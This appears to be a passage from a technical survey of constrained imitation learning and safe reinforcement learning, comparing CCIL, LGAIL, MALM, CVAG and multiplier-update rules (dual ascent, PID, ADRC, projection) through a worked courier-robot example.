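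Suppose the yard costs 1 and lies 30 steps beyond the turn. With CCIL's discount factor of 0.995, the discounted cost at the turn is 0.86. If the cost critic still predicts zero everywhere and κ is 0.97, the formula gives the turn a cost of only 0.35, less than half the correct value. The reward critic is harder to keep up to date than the cost critic because every discriminator update changes the reward, while the cost function stays fixed during training.

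One could instead train an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on the single reward r − λc while updating λ, as *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) describes. This requires only one critic, but its predictions become outdated whenever λ changes. If the expected remaining cost from some state is 3, raising λ from 1 to 2 makes the combined prediction wrong by 3, even though the robot and the yard have not changed. Shmueli and Shperberg point out that with separate critics for reward and cost, both estimates stay valid and only the weights used to combine them change. According to *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), PPO-Lagrangian, a standard method for constrained problems with a given reward, also keeps the two estimates separate.

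### The policy step

CCIL updates the policy by trust region policy optimisation. It chooses new parameters θ to maximise

average of [ π_θ(a|s) / π_old(a|s) × ( A_r(s,a) − λ A_c(s,a) ) ] + β H(π_θ)

subject to: average of KL( π_θ(·|s) to π_old(·|s) ) ≤ η.

The ratio measures how much more likely the new policy makes each recorded action. An action with a reward advantage of 0.5 and a cost advantage of 0.3 becomes more likely when λ is 1, because 0.5 − 0.3 is positive, and less likely when λ is 2, because 0.5 − 0.6 is negative.

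The constraint with η is the trust region. It keeps the step small because the advantages are computed for the old policy and become unreliable as the new policy moves away from it. But it limits the change in behaviour, not the change in cost, so a slightly higher probability of a rare action can still add a lot of cost if the action is dangerous enough.

If the policy changes too slowly, the discriminator easily distinguishes it from the expert and the rewards become extreme. Meanwhile, λ keeps rising until the policy responds, and may be far too high by then (the next section covers this). CCIL makes three policy updates for each discriminator update.

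Shmueli and Shperberg also rescale both advantages to mean zero and standard deviation one before combining them, so that λ = 1 always gives reward and cost equal weight. In one StarCraft battle, fixing λ at 1 instead of 0 reduced the average cost from 5.3 to 1.8, while at λ = 5 the agents avoided combat and never won. Rescaling would protect an imitator from jumps in the discriminator's reward, but late in training it could mostly amplify noise, because D approaches 0.5 everywhere and the true reward advantages approach zero as the imitator approaches the expert.

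### The multiplier step

The round ends by comparing the measured cost with the budget:

λ ← max(0, λ + α (J_k − b))

In CCIL, b is J_E, the average total cost of the recorded expert episodes. If this update lags, the robot keeps driving over budget with too small a penalty, or keeps avoiding the yard long after its cost has fallen.

The maximum with zero prevents λ from becoming negative, which would turn the cost into a bonus. CCIL's published pseudocode omits this clip, although its derivation requires λ ≥ 0. In CCIL, a negative multiplier would push a learner's cost back up towards the expert's if it fell below it, which is consistent with the aim of copying. With a prescribed limit, a negative multiplier could be harmful. If the company allowed 20 seconds in the yard and the driver used only 8, the robot could end up spending an extra 12 seconds among the forklifts to reach the limit.

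The clipped update also gives a simple bound on cost. Clipping can only raise λ, so the new λ is always at least the old λ plus α(J_k − b). Adding this up over K rounds, Shmueli and Shperberg show that the average measured cost exceeds the budget by at most

(λ_K − λ_0) / (αK).

If α is 0.01 and λ rises from 0 to 5 over 1,000 rounds, the average excess is at most 0.5. They note that the bound doesn't limit the number of episodes over budget or show that training converges. The bound also assumes plain gradient steps, whereas CCIL uses Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step according to the size of recent gradients.

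A correct multiplier can't make up for a missing cost signal. Shmueli and Shperberg give an example with a safe action that has reward 0 and cost 0, and an unsafe action that has reward 1 and cost 1. If a learned cost model predicts zero cost for both, the policy chooses the unsafe action at every λ, and λ rises forever, even though the budget is achievable.

They also argue for setting λ from measured cost rather than a model's predictions, because the learned model predicted less cost than the agents incurred in 17 of their 18 runs. CCIL uses measured cost, but its policy step uses discounted cost while J_k and J_E are undiscounted episode totals, an inconsistency that Shmueli and Shperberg acknowledge in their own method. With a discount factor of 0.995, the policy step counts less than 1% of the cost of a collision that an action causes 1,000 steps later, but the λ update counts all of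 it. The two updates therefore don't follow the gradients of any single objective, and the saddle point describes the loop only approximately.

### Where CCIL's objective comes from

Shao and colleagues derive the objective from inverse reinforcement learning. If the reward were known, the constrained problem would be to find

max over λ ≥ 0 of min over π of [ −R(π) + λ (C(π) − b) ],

where R(π) is the policy's expected total reward. They write d₀ for the limit b. Since the reward is unknown, they search for a reward function and a multiplier that make the expert look as good as possible next to its strongest rival:

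max over r and λ ≥ 0 of { min over π of [ −H(π) − R(π) + λ (C(π) − b) ] − [ −R(π_E) + λ (C(π_E) − b) ] }

The first square bracket is a rival policy's score, where lower is better, and the second is the expert's score. The entropy term favours rivals that behave more randomly.

The budget appears in both scores, as −λb in the first and as +λb once the second has been subtracted. These cancel, leaving

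max over r and λ ≥ 0 of min over π of [ −H(π) − R(π) + R(π_E) + λ (C(π) − C(π_E)) ].

The expert's cost has now replaced the budget, whatever the budget was. If the company starts the derivation with a limit of 0.2 yard visits per trip and the driver averages 0.8, the resulting objective allows 0.8. The budget also has no effect in the workshop paper's algorithm, which lists a maximum cost d₀ among its inputs but doesn't use it in any update. The 2024 version drops that input and computes J_E on its first line.

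The rest of the derivation follows GAIL. If the reward can be any function at all, it may overfit the recordings, so Shao and colleagues add a regulariser, a term ψ(r) that discourages some reward functions. Rewriting the reward and cost terms with occupancy measures turns them into

Σ (ρ_π(s,a) − ρ_E(s,a)) (λ c(s,a) − r(s,a)).

This is linear in ρ_π for fixed r and λ, and in r and λ for fixed ρ_π. The entropy and the regulariser add the curvature needed for a minimax theorem, so the minimum and maximum can be swapped. Strict concavity of the entropy then makes the best policy unique. Inferring a reward and a multiplier and then running reinforcement learning therefore gives the same policy as solving the combined saddle-point problem. With GAIL's choice of ψ, the search over rewards becomes a search over discriminators, with r = −log D, which gives CCIL's objective.

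The budget can be replaced by the expert's cost if the expert solved the constrained problem. By complementary slackness, either the expert's multiplier is zero and the cost term vanishes, or the expert's cost equals the budget. An expert who exceeds the budget did not solve that problem, so there is no constrained optimum for inverse reinforcement learning to explain. The proof therefore supports CCIL, whose budget is the expert's own cost, but not the same objective with a budget below the expert's cost.

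A lower limit needs a more direct argument, which starts from the constrained divergence problem and applies the duality theory of the previous section. The argument works for occupancy measures as long as some policy's cost is strictly below the limit. That policy's divergence from the expert is always finite, because Jensen-Shannon divergence can't exceed log 2.

### What a budget equal to the expert's cost can do

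Since a perfect copy of the expert already meets CCIL's budget, the cost term can only help where the copy falls short. The best practical case for the method seems to be rare, high-cost events. Suppose the expert collides in 0.1% of steps and the learner in 0.2%, with everything else the same. Over 1,000 steps, the learner has two collisions to the expert's one, so its cost is double. Yet the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two is only about one eight-thousandth of its maximum. A neural-network discriminator could easily fail to detect this difference, or give it too little weight for the policy to respond. But the learner's cost of 2 exceeds the budget of 1, so CCIL's multiplier raises the penalty.

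The entropy bonus can also push the learner over budget. If a careful driver uses the yard on 20% of trips and β is 0.1, the robot would use it on about 24% of trips without the constraint, because the bonus rewards a more even split between the two routes. A multiplier of 0.14 brings the robot back to 20%. With the original driver, who uses the yard on 80% of trips, the bonus pulls the robot below the budget and the constraint has no effect. Shao and colleagues set the entropy weight to zero in their experiments, so this mechanism cannot explain their results.

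When data is limited, an unrepresentative sample shifts both the discriminator's examples and the budget, because they come from the same recordings. If only six of ten recorded trips happen to go through the yard, the robot gets a target of 60% and a budget of 0.6. The constraint is more useful in states the recordings don't cover, where the discriminator has little basis for judging the robot's actions but the cost function still applies.

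If the expert incurs no cost, the budget J_E is zero. J_k can't be negative, so J_k − J_E can't be either. Every collision raises λ, and nothing lowers it. A few early accidents could leave the robot with a large penalty for the rest of training, even after it has learned to drive as safely as the expert.

Shao and colleagues designed CCIL for cases where sensors measure a cost, such as an electric vehicle's battery level or temperature, but nobody has specified a safe range. Matching the expert's average cost is a sensible default there. Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2018) had already set a relative standard in *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, which requires the learner to do at least as well as the expert in terms of a risk profile. A perfect copy of the expert also meets this standard automatically, because a matching occupancy measure implies the same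 policy and therefore the same distribution of outcomes. *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (2026) does not need a known cost function and instead treats the expert's data as safe and the learner's as unsafe. All three methods use the expert's behavior to define what is acceptable.

### A prescribed limit below the expert's cost

LGAIL lets the user set a cost limit that differs from the expert's cost. Cheng and colleagues aim to learn policies for a range of prescribed limits from a single expert dataset, so the company could use the same recordings to train one robot for a quiet depot and another, with a lower limit, for a busy one. The recordings don't need cost labels, because LGAIL only has to measure the learner's cost, whereas CCIL also needs the expert's cost to set its budget.

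Training alternates between optimising the discriminator and reinforcement learning with the multiplier.

When the limit is below the expert's cost, the learner cannot copy the expert perfectly, and the discriminator and multiplier settle at different values from CCIL's. The table gives the exact solutions for the driver who uses the yard on 80% of trips, with a cost of 1 per yard trip and no entropy bonus.

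| At the solution | CCIL | LGAIL with a limit of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Robot's trips through the yard | 80% | 20% |
| D for the yard and the detour | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.2 and 0.8 |
| Reward for the yard and the detour | 0.69 and 0.69 | 1.61 and 0.22 |
| Multiplier | 0 | 1.39 |
| Best possible discriminator accuracy | 50% | 80% |

In the LGAIL column, the discriminator still classifies 80% of trips correctly after training has fully succeeded. As in the earlier reverse-KL example, the penalty exactly offsets the yard's extra reward. An engineer used to GAIL might mistake the discriminator's accuracy for a sign of failure.

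This balance depends on keeping both the discriminator and the multiplier up to date. If the discriminator lags while the robot is reducing its yard trips, it underestimates the growing difference from the driver, so the reward for going back is too small. The existing penalty then pushes the robot below 20%. CCIL needs less balancing near its solution, where the imitation reward is flat and the multiplier is zero.

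Cheng and colleagues analyze LGAIL's convergence and safety. Cheng (2023), in the thesis *Towards Viable Imitation Learning*, writes that the framework produces policies that are theoretically guaranteed to satisfy the prescribed limit.

The choice of limit also affects how to interpret comparisons between the two methods. When Shao and colleagues compared LGAIL with CCIL, they set LGAIL's limit at 90% of the lowest cost of any expert episode. CCIL's limit was the expert's average cost, so LGAIL had to imitate the same expert under a stricter limit. The courier's lowest-cost trips avoid the yard entirely, so the same rule would set LGAIL's limit at zero.

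## Updating the multiplier without oscillation

Each training round ends with the update λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_k − b)), where J_k is the learner's measured cost in round k, b is the budget, and α is the step size. This rule is called dual ascent. For the best policy at a given λ, cost minus budget is the slope of the dual function, so each update moves λ towards the function's maximum. Choosing α is hard because a small step size leaves the learner over budget for a long time, while a large one makes its cost swing above and below the budget.

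Both problems appear in the two-route example. The robot's odds of taking the yard are 4 exp(−λ), the budget is 0.2 and the correct multiplier is 2.77. Suppose λ starts at zero and the robot switches to its best policy after every update. Its probability of taking the yard then changes as follows.

| Step size | Start | Update 1 | Update 2 | Update 3 | Update 4 | Update 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
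| 1 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.51 | 0.00 |

With a step size of 1, the robot never overshoots, but it is over budget in every round and still takes the yard on 25% of trips after ten updates. With a step size of 10, it overshoots badly at first and then settles quickly, and with a step size of 20 it never settles.

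Near the solution, a small rise in λ lowers the yard probability by p(1 − p) = 0.16 times the rise, so each update multiplies the error in λ by 1 − 0.16α. The error shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1. If the step size α is above 12.5, the factor is below −1, and λ moves away from the solution even when it starts very close to it.

The limit of 12.5 is specific to this problem and its units. With a budget of 0.5, the limit is 8. If the company counts each crossing as ten seconds instead of one trip, the limit falls from 12.5 to 0.125.

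### Why a slow policy overshoots

A neural-network policy moves towards its best response gradually. Suppose that in each round the robot's log-odds move a tenth of the way towards the best response to the current λ, and take α = 1, which was safe before. The robot now takes 14 rounds to get under budget. By then λ has climbed to 5.1, nearly twice the correct value, because it has been adding up the excess from each round. The yard probability keeps falling to 6%, then rises as λ slowly declines, exceeding the budget again and reaching 25% around round 55.

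λ peaks just as the cost crosses the budget, since that is when the excess changes sign. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020), describe this pattern as a 90° phase shift between cost and multiplier, and identify it as typical of integral control, in which a controller responds only to the accumulated error.

In this example, a step size α below about 0.16 removes the oscillation, but λ then rises by less than 0.1 per round and the robot stays over budget for at least 30 rounds. CCIL's use of Adam probably makes the lag worse, because Adam averages recent gradients and so keeps increasing λ for a while after the cost has come down.

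### Proportional and derivative terms

Stooke and colleagues replace the running sum with a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, the standard device for holding a temperature or a speed at a set value. In the form most libraries use, the multiplier is

λ_k = max(0, K_P e_k + K_I I_k + K_D d_k).

Here e_k = J_k − b is the current excess, I_k is the running sum of the excesses (kept at or above zero), and d_k is the rise in cost since the last round, or zero if the cost fell. The user sets the gains K_P, K_I and K_D. With K_P = K_D = 0, the rule is essentially dual ascent.

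The proportional term responds to an excess immediately and disappears when the excess does. Adding a proportional term with K_P = 5 to the slow robot, with K_I = 1, raises the lowest yard probability from 6% to 16%. The derivative term raises λ while the cost is still climbing toward the budget.

Both terms also pass noise into λ. If the company estimates the yard probability from 20 trips, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.09, which becomes 0.45 in λ when K_P = 5. The derivative term is worse, because it takes the difference of two noisy measurements and keeps only the increases. With K_D = 10, it would add about 0.5 to λ on average even if the true cost never changed, and the integral term would have to fall to compensate. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, call PID highly sensitive to its gains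 and say that good settings rarely transfer between tasks. Many users seem to set the derivative gain to zero.

Tests have not clearly favoured PID. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID and plain dual ascent, even after considerable tuning. On a task where a simulated car drives to a goal, the average cost during training was 13.7 with PID, 16.7 with dual ascent and 19.9 with no constraint. But PID's worst episodes had higher costs, with a 99th percentile of 83 compared with 64 for dual ascent. Neither method converged on a simulated reaching arm.

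### Return against cost for a range of multipliers

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough test so far in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which they later extended from four tasks to eight. For each task, they trained policies with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10 and plotted final return against final cost. They then compared three ways of setting λ (fixed at the value read off the curve, dual ascent, and PID) under two cost limits. With ten random seeds per setting, they did 2,480 training runs of 35 million steps each.

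The curves differ a lot between tasks, so a good λ for one task is a poor guide to a good λ for another. For a simulated hopping robot, return rises steeply with permitted cost up to a cost of about 25, flattens until about 300, and then steepens again. Reading λ off the curve is also unreliable. On a task where a robot moves in a circle, the multiplier chosen for a limit of 25 gave an average cost of 4.75. On a simulated walker with the same limit, the fixed multiplier gave a cost of 3.0 and the two adaptive rules gave 22.6 and 29.8.

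In Spoor and colleagues' original four tasks, dual ascent matched the best fixed multiplier on two and beat it on the other two. Duality theory doesn't predict an advantage for an adaptive λ, since the optimum is the same. They attribute the advantage to the different path that learning takes, which seems right because a policy that starts with a small penalty can learn the task first and reduce its constraint violations later.

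Spoor and colleagues found that neither dual ascent nor PID was consistently better across tasks, or across limits within a task. They tried only one PID setting, without a derivative term, which they describe as the usual choice in practice. The variation between seeds mattered more than the choice of rule. On a simulated cheetah, one adaptive rule had an average cost of 16.8, well within the limit, but a standard deviation of 28, so a single training run could still exceed the limit. Spoor and colleagues raise the possibility of training with a stricter limit than the one that matters, which would help but reduce return somewhat.

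Sometimes the cost budget hardly affects the result. In *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026), a plain Lagrangian learner on a simulated racing task had a final cost between 40.7 and 46.5 whether its budget was 15, 25 or 35, and its return barely changed. The result comes from a single seed, and λ may not have had time to grow in the million steps of the run. Testing only one budget would not have revealed how little effect the budget had.

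### Rescaling the objective

The policy step uses the combined advantage A_r − λA_c, which grows with λ. An optimiser with a fixed learning rate can therefore take its largest steps when the penalty is highest. SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of a library of constrained learning algorithms, divides the combined advantage by 1 + λ. This gives reward a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and cost a weight of λ/(1 + λ), so at λ = 9 the weights are 0.1 and 0.9. The division doesn't change the best policy for a given λ.

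Rescaling the objective would have no effect on CCIL as Shao and colleagues ran it. They set the entropy weight to zero, and a trust-region step has the same size and direction whatever positive number multiplies the objective.

Spoor and colleagues, following Stooke and colleagues, use a stronger version that also multiplies the cost gradient by the ratio of the two gradients' lengths. Reward and cost then affect the update equally at λ = 1 on every task, whatever their units. But if the gradients are exact, they can cancel only when their weights are equal, because their lengths have been made equal, so λ would have to end at 1 for every budget that binds. In practice, much of each gradient's length is noise and λ can settle at other values, but it still isn't the shadow price of the budget.

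### Estimating the disturbance

PID reacts to changes in the cost without modeling their cause. Zhang and colleagues adapt active disturbance rejection control (ADRC) from engineering to estimate that cause. ADRC models the second derivative of the cost as an unknown disturbance minus λ. (The published equation adds λ, but the update rule only works if λ is subtracted.) The disturbance covers everything else that affects the cost, including noise, changes in the policy, and errors in the model. An observer, a small filter running alongside training, estimates the disturbance from the measured costs, and λ then cancels it.

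ADRC also replaces the budget with a moving target r(t) that starts at the learner's current cost and falls smoothly to b. For the courier's robot, which starts at 0.8, a tightening speed of 0.1 gives a target of 0.64 after ten rounds, 0.44 after 20 and 0.22 after 50. The gap between cost and target stays small, so λ accumulates less excess. However, the moving target allows the robot to exceed the real budget early in training, which is harmless in a simulator but not in a yard where forklifts operate.

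Substituting the observer's estimate into the rule gives

λ = (k_p + ωk_d)(J − r) + (k_d + ω)(J′ − r′) + ωk_p ∫(J − r) dt − r″,

where k_p and k_d are gains, ω is the observer's speed and primes are derivatives over training time. If the target stays fixed at b, this is just a PID rule with its three gains written differently. Any improvement over a well-tuned PID controller must therefore come from the moving target or from a better choice of gains. Zhang and colleagues do derive a lower bound on ω that guarantees stability, which should reduce trial and error, although it depends on how sharply the disturbance can change, and that has to be estimated or guessed.

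The reported reductions on tasks from OmniSafe, a standard benchmark suite, are large: up to 74% in the rate of violations, 89% in their size and 67% in average cost, with competitive reward. These figures are best cases rather than averages.

### Replacing the running sum

Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, drop the running sum altogether. They start from the observation that for a fixed policy the Lagrangian is linear in λ. Its exact solution is zero when the policy is under budget and the largest allowed value when it is over, with a jump in between. Dual ascent avoids the jump only by moving slowly. Their method instead chooses the λ that minimises

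τ log E[ exp((R − λC)/τ) ] + λ(b − J) + λ²/(2β),

where R and C are the total reward and cost of a recorded episode, J is the average of C, and τ and β are settings. The quadratic term makes the solution unique and continuous, and a simple search finds it without a step size. Between its limits the solution satisfies

λ = β (J + m − b),

where m is another average of the episodes' cost that gives more weight to episodes with high penalised reward. So λ becomes positive when J + m exceeds b, which can happen while J is still within the budget. If the most rewarding trips are the ones through the yard, the penalty starts early.

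Without a running sum, however, the cost need not end at the budget. The two-route problem shows this when the reward is the logarithm of the driver's probability, the entropy bonus has weight 1 (together these reproduce reverse KL) and τ = 1. With β = 10, the policy and multiplier balance when the robot takes the yard on 29% of trips, well over the budget of 20%. With β = 200, they balance at 17%. Only β = 47 gives exactly 20%, and the formula for that value contains λ*, which the procedure is meant to find. Yu and colleagues state this condition and bound the violation for other values of β. The bound shrinks as β grows, but their convergence proof needs β to be small enough that the policy and multiplier don't respond too strongly to each other.

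Their tests include HASARD, a benchmark in which the learner sees only a first-person camera image. In 6 of its 18 combinations of task and difficulty, the method earned more reward on average than the human baseline and kept its mean cost within the budget. In four of those six, its mean cost was also lower than the human's. This is a strong result for the method as a whole, even if the balance between J and b depends on tuning.

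*CSPO* keeps dual ascent and adds a correction to λ only while the learner is over budget, so the solutions to the constrained problem stay the same. The correction is proportional to the excess and divided by the squared length of the cost gradient, which makes it smaller where a small change in the policy has a large effect on cost. It behaves much like a proportional term whose gain adjusts automatically.

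### When the reward is a discriminator

The tests of PID, ADRC, structural dual adaptation and CSPO described above all used a given reward. In adversarial imitation, the reward is −log D, which changes as the robot's behavior changes.

Some of this change helps, because the discriminator raises the reward for taking the yard when λ overshoots and the robot becomes too cautious. With an up-to-date discriminator, the yard's reward exceeds the detour's by 1.39 when the robot takes the yard on 20% of trips, and by 2.47 when it does so on 6%. A fixed reward would not counteract the overshoot in this way.

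A lagging discriminator adds a second source of delay. The policy then follows an outdated reward while λ responds to an outdated cost, and a controller tuned for one delay can easily be unstable with two. ADRC looks best suited in theory, since it can treat a drifting reward as another disturbance, but its stability bound assumes that the disturbance and its rate of change are limited. A reward that jumps from 1 to 9 may violate that assumption. Structural dual adaptation is more sensitive to extreme rewards because it exponentiates episode rewards. A few episodes with extreme discriminator outputs could determine m almost by themselves, so clipping the reward would probably be necessary.

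Imitation learning also makes the gains harder to tune. When the reward is given, an engineer can try several gains and keep the one that produces the highest return within budget. An imitation learner has no return to compare, and discriminator scores from different runs aren't on the same scale.

### MALM's second update

Shao and colleagues did address the multiplier within adversarial imitation. Their method MALM is CCIL with an extra update of λ in every round, and it did best overall in their experiments (a later section gives the scores). It divides the state-action pairs of each batch at random into 70% for training and 30% for validation. The training part goes through the usual CCIL updates, including dual ascent on the learner's cost minus the expert's. MALM then takes the validation part and moves λ down the gradient of an outer loss,

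average of ( A_r(s,a) − λ c(s,a) )².

They call this a meta-gradient, a term for adjusting a training setting based on how well the trained model performs on other data. A full meta-gradient would account for how changing λ changes the policy, but MALM's pseudocode only differentiates the formula above with respect to λ, holding the data fixed. The validation set is also not fully independent of the training set, because consecutive steps of one trip can be split between the two.

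The outer loss contains neither the budget nor the expert's cost. To see what it does, suppose each step costs 0 or 1. Steps without cost don't depend on λ, so the minimum is at

λ = average reward advantage over the costly steps.

If 5% of the validation steps are costly, the update as printed closes 10% of the distance to this value in every round.

When the budget equals the expert's cost, that pull is useful. If the policy nearly matches the expert, the reward advantages are close to zero, so the outer loss pulls λ towards zero, which is its correct value. The pull acts as a leak in the running sum, so constraint violations from early training gradually lose their influence on λ. This may well be why MALM improves on CCIL, though the published comparison doesn't rule out other explanations, such as a different effective step size.

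When the budget is below the expert's cost, the same pull biases λ. At the solution for a budget of 0.2, the yard's reward exceeds the detour's by λ* = 1.39. The yard's reward advantage is only 0.8 × 1.39 = 1.11, because it is measured against the robot's average over all trips, a fifth of which already go through the yard. The outer loss therefore pulls λ below its correct value, and dual ascent can balance this pull only if the robot stays over budget. The bias would often be larger on longer trips. Once the robot is in the yard, a costly step may be unavoidable and have no reward advantage, but the loss still compares that advantage with the step's full cost. An engineer who wants to enforce a prescribed limit should omit the outer update, or at least check the final cost against the limit.

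### Last-iterate convergence

Many convergence proofs for primal-dual training hold even when the policy oscillates, because they concern a mixture of all the policies from training rather than the final one. With a step size of 20, the two-route robot's policy never settles, but its first 13 policies use the yard on 20.6% of trips on average. A company could roughly meet the budget by storing all the policies and drawing one at random for each trip. If it deployed only the last one, the robot might avoid the yard completely or use it on half its trips.

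Last-iterate convergence means that the final policy itself approaches the optimum, in both objective and constraint. Lu and colleagues prove this for a method simple enough to use. In a two-action example much like the courier's, they show that a standard primal-dual method keeps oscillating while theirs converges.

Their method uses the entropy term mentioned earlier and also shrinks λ slightly in every round. This is the same kind of leak as in MALM, except that the user controls its size and the proof accounts for the bias. The number of policy-gradient evaluations needed to get within ε of the optimum grows as 1/ε^3.5, ignoring logarithmic factors, if training starts by solving the first policy problem accurately. Halving the error therefore takes about 11 times as many evaluations. With K policy updates per multiplier update, the exponent becomes 2 + 3/2^K, which is 2.75 for two updates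 and approaches 2 as K grows. Without the accurate start, the exponent is 5 for one policy update per multiplier update.

Earlier proofs often required the starting states to cover the whole environment, which rules out a robot that always leaves from the same depot. Lu and colleagues remove that requirement and allow several constraints. They still assume a fixed reward between 0 and 1. They also assume either a finite table of states and actions or a log-linear policy, whose log-probabilities are linear in chosen features apart from a normalising term. In the log-linear case, the features must also be expressive enough to keep the approximation error below roughly ε⁴.

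This result doesn't cover adversarial imitation, because its reward keeps changing and its policy is a neural network. Imitation by per-step reverse KL is much closer to the setting the result covers. If the expert's action probabilities are known and never near zero, their logarithm is a fixed, bounded reward, and minimising the divergence is the same as maximising that reward plus an entropy bonus. The analysis would probably extend to that case with small changes, but the probabilities aren't available from recordings alone.

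## Enforcing the limit without a multiplier

A multiplier suits a budget on average cost but not a limit that must hold at every moment, such as a rule that the robot must never come within a metre of a moving forklift. If each close approach has a cost of 1 and the budget is zero, the multiplier λ may need to be infinite, as earlier sections showed, and it can only rise during training. Engineers therefore usually enforce such limits by restricting what the robot can do in each state.

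The two kinds of limit aren't interchangeable. A robot that never comes close to a forklift meets any budget on close approaches, but a budget of 0.2 approaches per trip still allows one on every fifth trip. A rule about which actions are safe in each state, however, can't limit use of the yard to 40% of trips, because the junction is the same state on every trip.

| Mechanism | Limit it enforces | What it needs |
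|---|---|---|
| Alternating updates | expected total cost | the learner's measured cost |
| Projection during training | every action, in the training states | the nearest safe action in each state |
| Safety layer in the policy | every state, in the worst case | a model of the world and fallback manoeuvres |
| Run-time cost tracking | expected total cost, checked during each trip | a safe policy and a model that knows its own uncertainty |

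### Alternating between imitation and cost reduction

Cost-violation-based alternating gradient (CVAG), the third method from Shao and colleagues, keeps CCIL's discriminator, critics and trust region but has no λ. In each round it compares the learner's measured cost J_k with the expert's average cost J_E. If J_k is no higher than J_E, the policy step maximises

average of [ π_θ(a|s) / π_old(a|s) × A_r(s,a) ],

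which is pure imitation. Otherwise it minimises the same average with the cost advantage A_c in place of A_r, which is pure cost reduction. Replacing J_E with b would adapt the rule to a prescribed budget.

CRPO (constraint-rectified policy optimisation, 2021) had already applied this test to problems with a given reward. Its convergence proof doesn't extend to a reward that a discriminator changes every round. Shao and colleagues present CVAG as an intuitive rule.

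The rule has no multiplier to initialise and no gains to tune. It also has no running sum, so a long period over budget doesn't leave a large penalty behind. Its weakness is chattering, where the policy bounces back and forth across the budget, because a trust-region step is the same size even when the robot is only slightly over or under. Suppose the courier's robot takes the yard on 20% of trips, exactly its budget, and each step may change the policy by a KL divergence of 0.01. An imitation step raises the share to about 26%, a cost step brings it back to around 20%, and another may lower it to 15%. The share keeps moving within that range for as long as training continues. A trust region a hundred times smaller would make the swings ten times smaller, but the robot would need about ten times as many rounds to get near the budget.

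Noise makes this worse when the limit is the expert's own average cost. Even a perfect copy of the expert would fail the test by chance in about half of all rounds. Shao and colleagues collect 2,000 steps per round, which is only two episodes of a 1,000-step task. Each failure triggers a full-sized step towards lower cost that ignores imitation, and this might undo some of the robot's smooth braking as well as its yard trips. CCIL would raise λ slightly after the same measurement.

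*SB-TRPO* (2025) describes this oscillation in CRPO as the motivation for PCRPO, the softer switching method of *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024). *Enhancing Efficiency of Safe Reinforcement Learning via Sample Manipulation* (2024) builds on PCRPO and uses three modes. It only reduces cost when cost is well above the limit, only increases reward when cost is well below the limit, and does both in a band around the limit. Within that band, if the reward and cost gradients conflict, it removes from each the part that opposes the other. Otherwise, it takes a weighted combination of the two.

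The band can replace chattering with a dead zone, where the policy stops changing. In the two-route example, imitation and cost reduction push in exactly opposite directions, so removing the conflicting parts leaves no update. With a band from 15% to 25%, a robot that approached from above would stop just below 25%, which is still over budget. A robot with many skills can still learn inside the band, for example by improving its braking without changing how often it uses the yard.

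Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, raise a further objection to feasibility tests. When the limit binds, the best policy uses the whole budget, yet one that uses only a tenth of it passes the test just as easily. Their method splits each update in two. One part increases reward while leaving cost unchanged to first order, and the other moves cost towards the budget from whichever side the policy is on. Writing g_r and g_c for the reward and cost gradients and k for a chosen strength, the update is

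g_r − [ (g_r · g_c) / ‖g_c‖² + k (J − b) / ‖g_c‖ ] g_c.

The bracket acts as a multiplier, but the method recalculates it in each round. In the courier example with a budget of 0.2 and an optimal discriminator, the bracket equals 1.39 at the solution, the same value of λ that LGAIL has to find by trial.

Fan and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients and under regularity conditions, the cost converges to the budget. This is the right target if the expert exceeds the budget. If the expert is within budget, an imitator would need to switch off the second part of the update, which would otherwise push the robot to use up the remaining budget, as a negative multiplier would. Fan and colleagues tested the method on one navigation task with a given reward.

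The benchmark *CRAX* compares CRPO with multiplier methods more broadly, also with given rewards. Over eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, CRPO ended within its cost limit in 58% of cases and PPO-Lagrangian in 96%. At the hardest level, the figures were 38% and 100%. But PPO-Lagrangian was often too conservative to earn much reward. CRPO had the highest reward of any safe method in three of the 24 cases and PPO-Lagrangian in two, so CRPO's greater risk brought little advantage in reward.

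### Projecting actions onto the safe set during training

A different approach corrects the policy's actions one state at a time. Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, start with recorded states and expert actions, which need not be safe. They also assume a procedure that finds the safe action closest to any proposed one, known as the projection onto the safe set. Training repeats two operations:

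1. Take one behavioural cloning step towards the expert's actions.
2. Take K safety steps, each of which moves the network's own actions towards their projections.

After training, the network drives alone, with no filter to correct it.

The obvious alternative is to add a weighted safety penalty to the cloning loss. *A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing* (Cao, Joa and Borrelli, 2025) does this with a classifier that estimates whether the next state is safe. The weighting introduces a bias, which is easy to calculate when the penalty is the squared distance to the safe set. Suppose the courier drives past the yard gate at 10 km/h, where the limit is 6. With equal weights on imitation and safety, the total loss is lowest at 8 km/h. With nine times the weight on safety, it is lowest at 6.4. No finite weight gives 6, because the gradient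 of the penalty is zero at the limit and the gradient of the imitation loss is not.

Interleaving avoids this compromise. If a cloning step moves the robot's speed a tenth of the way from 6 to 10 km/h, the speed reaches 6.4 km/h. If each safety step then removes half of the excess, eight safety steps leave the speed less than 0.002 km/h over the limit. Cao and Borrelli prove that the excess in the training states shrinks to zero if K grows as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

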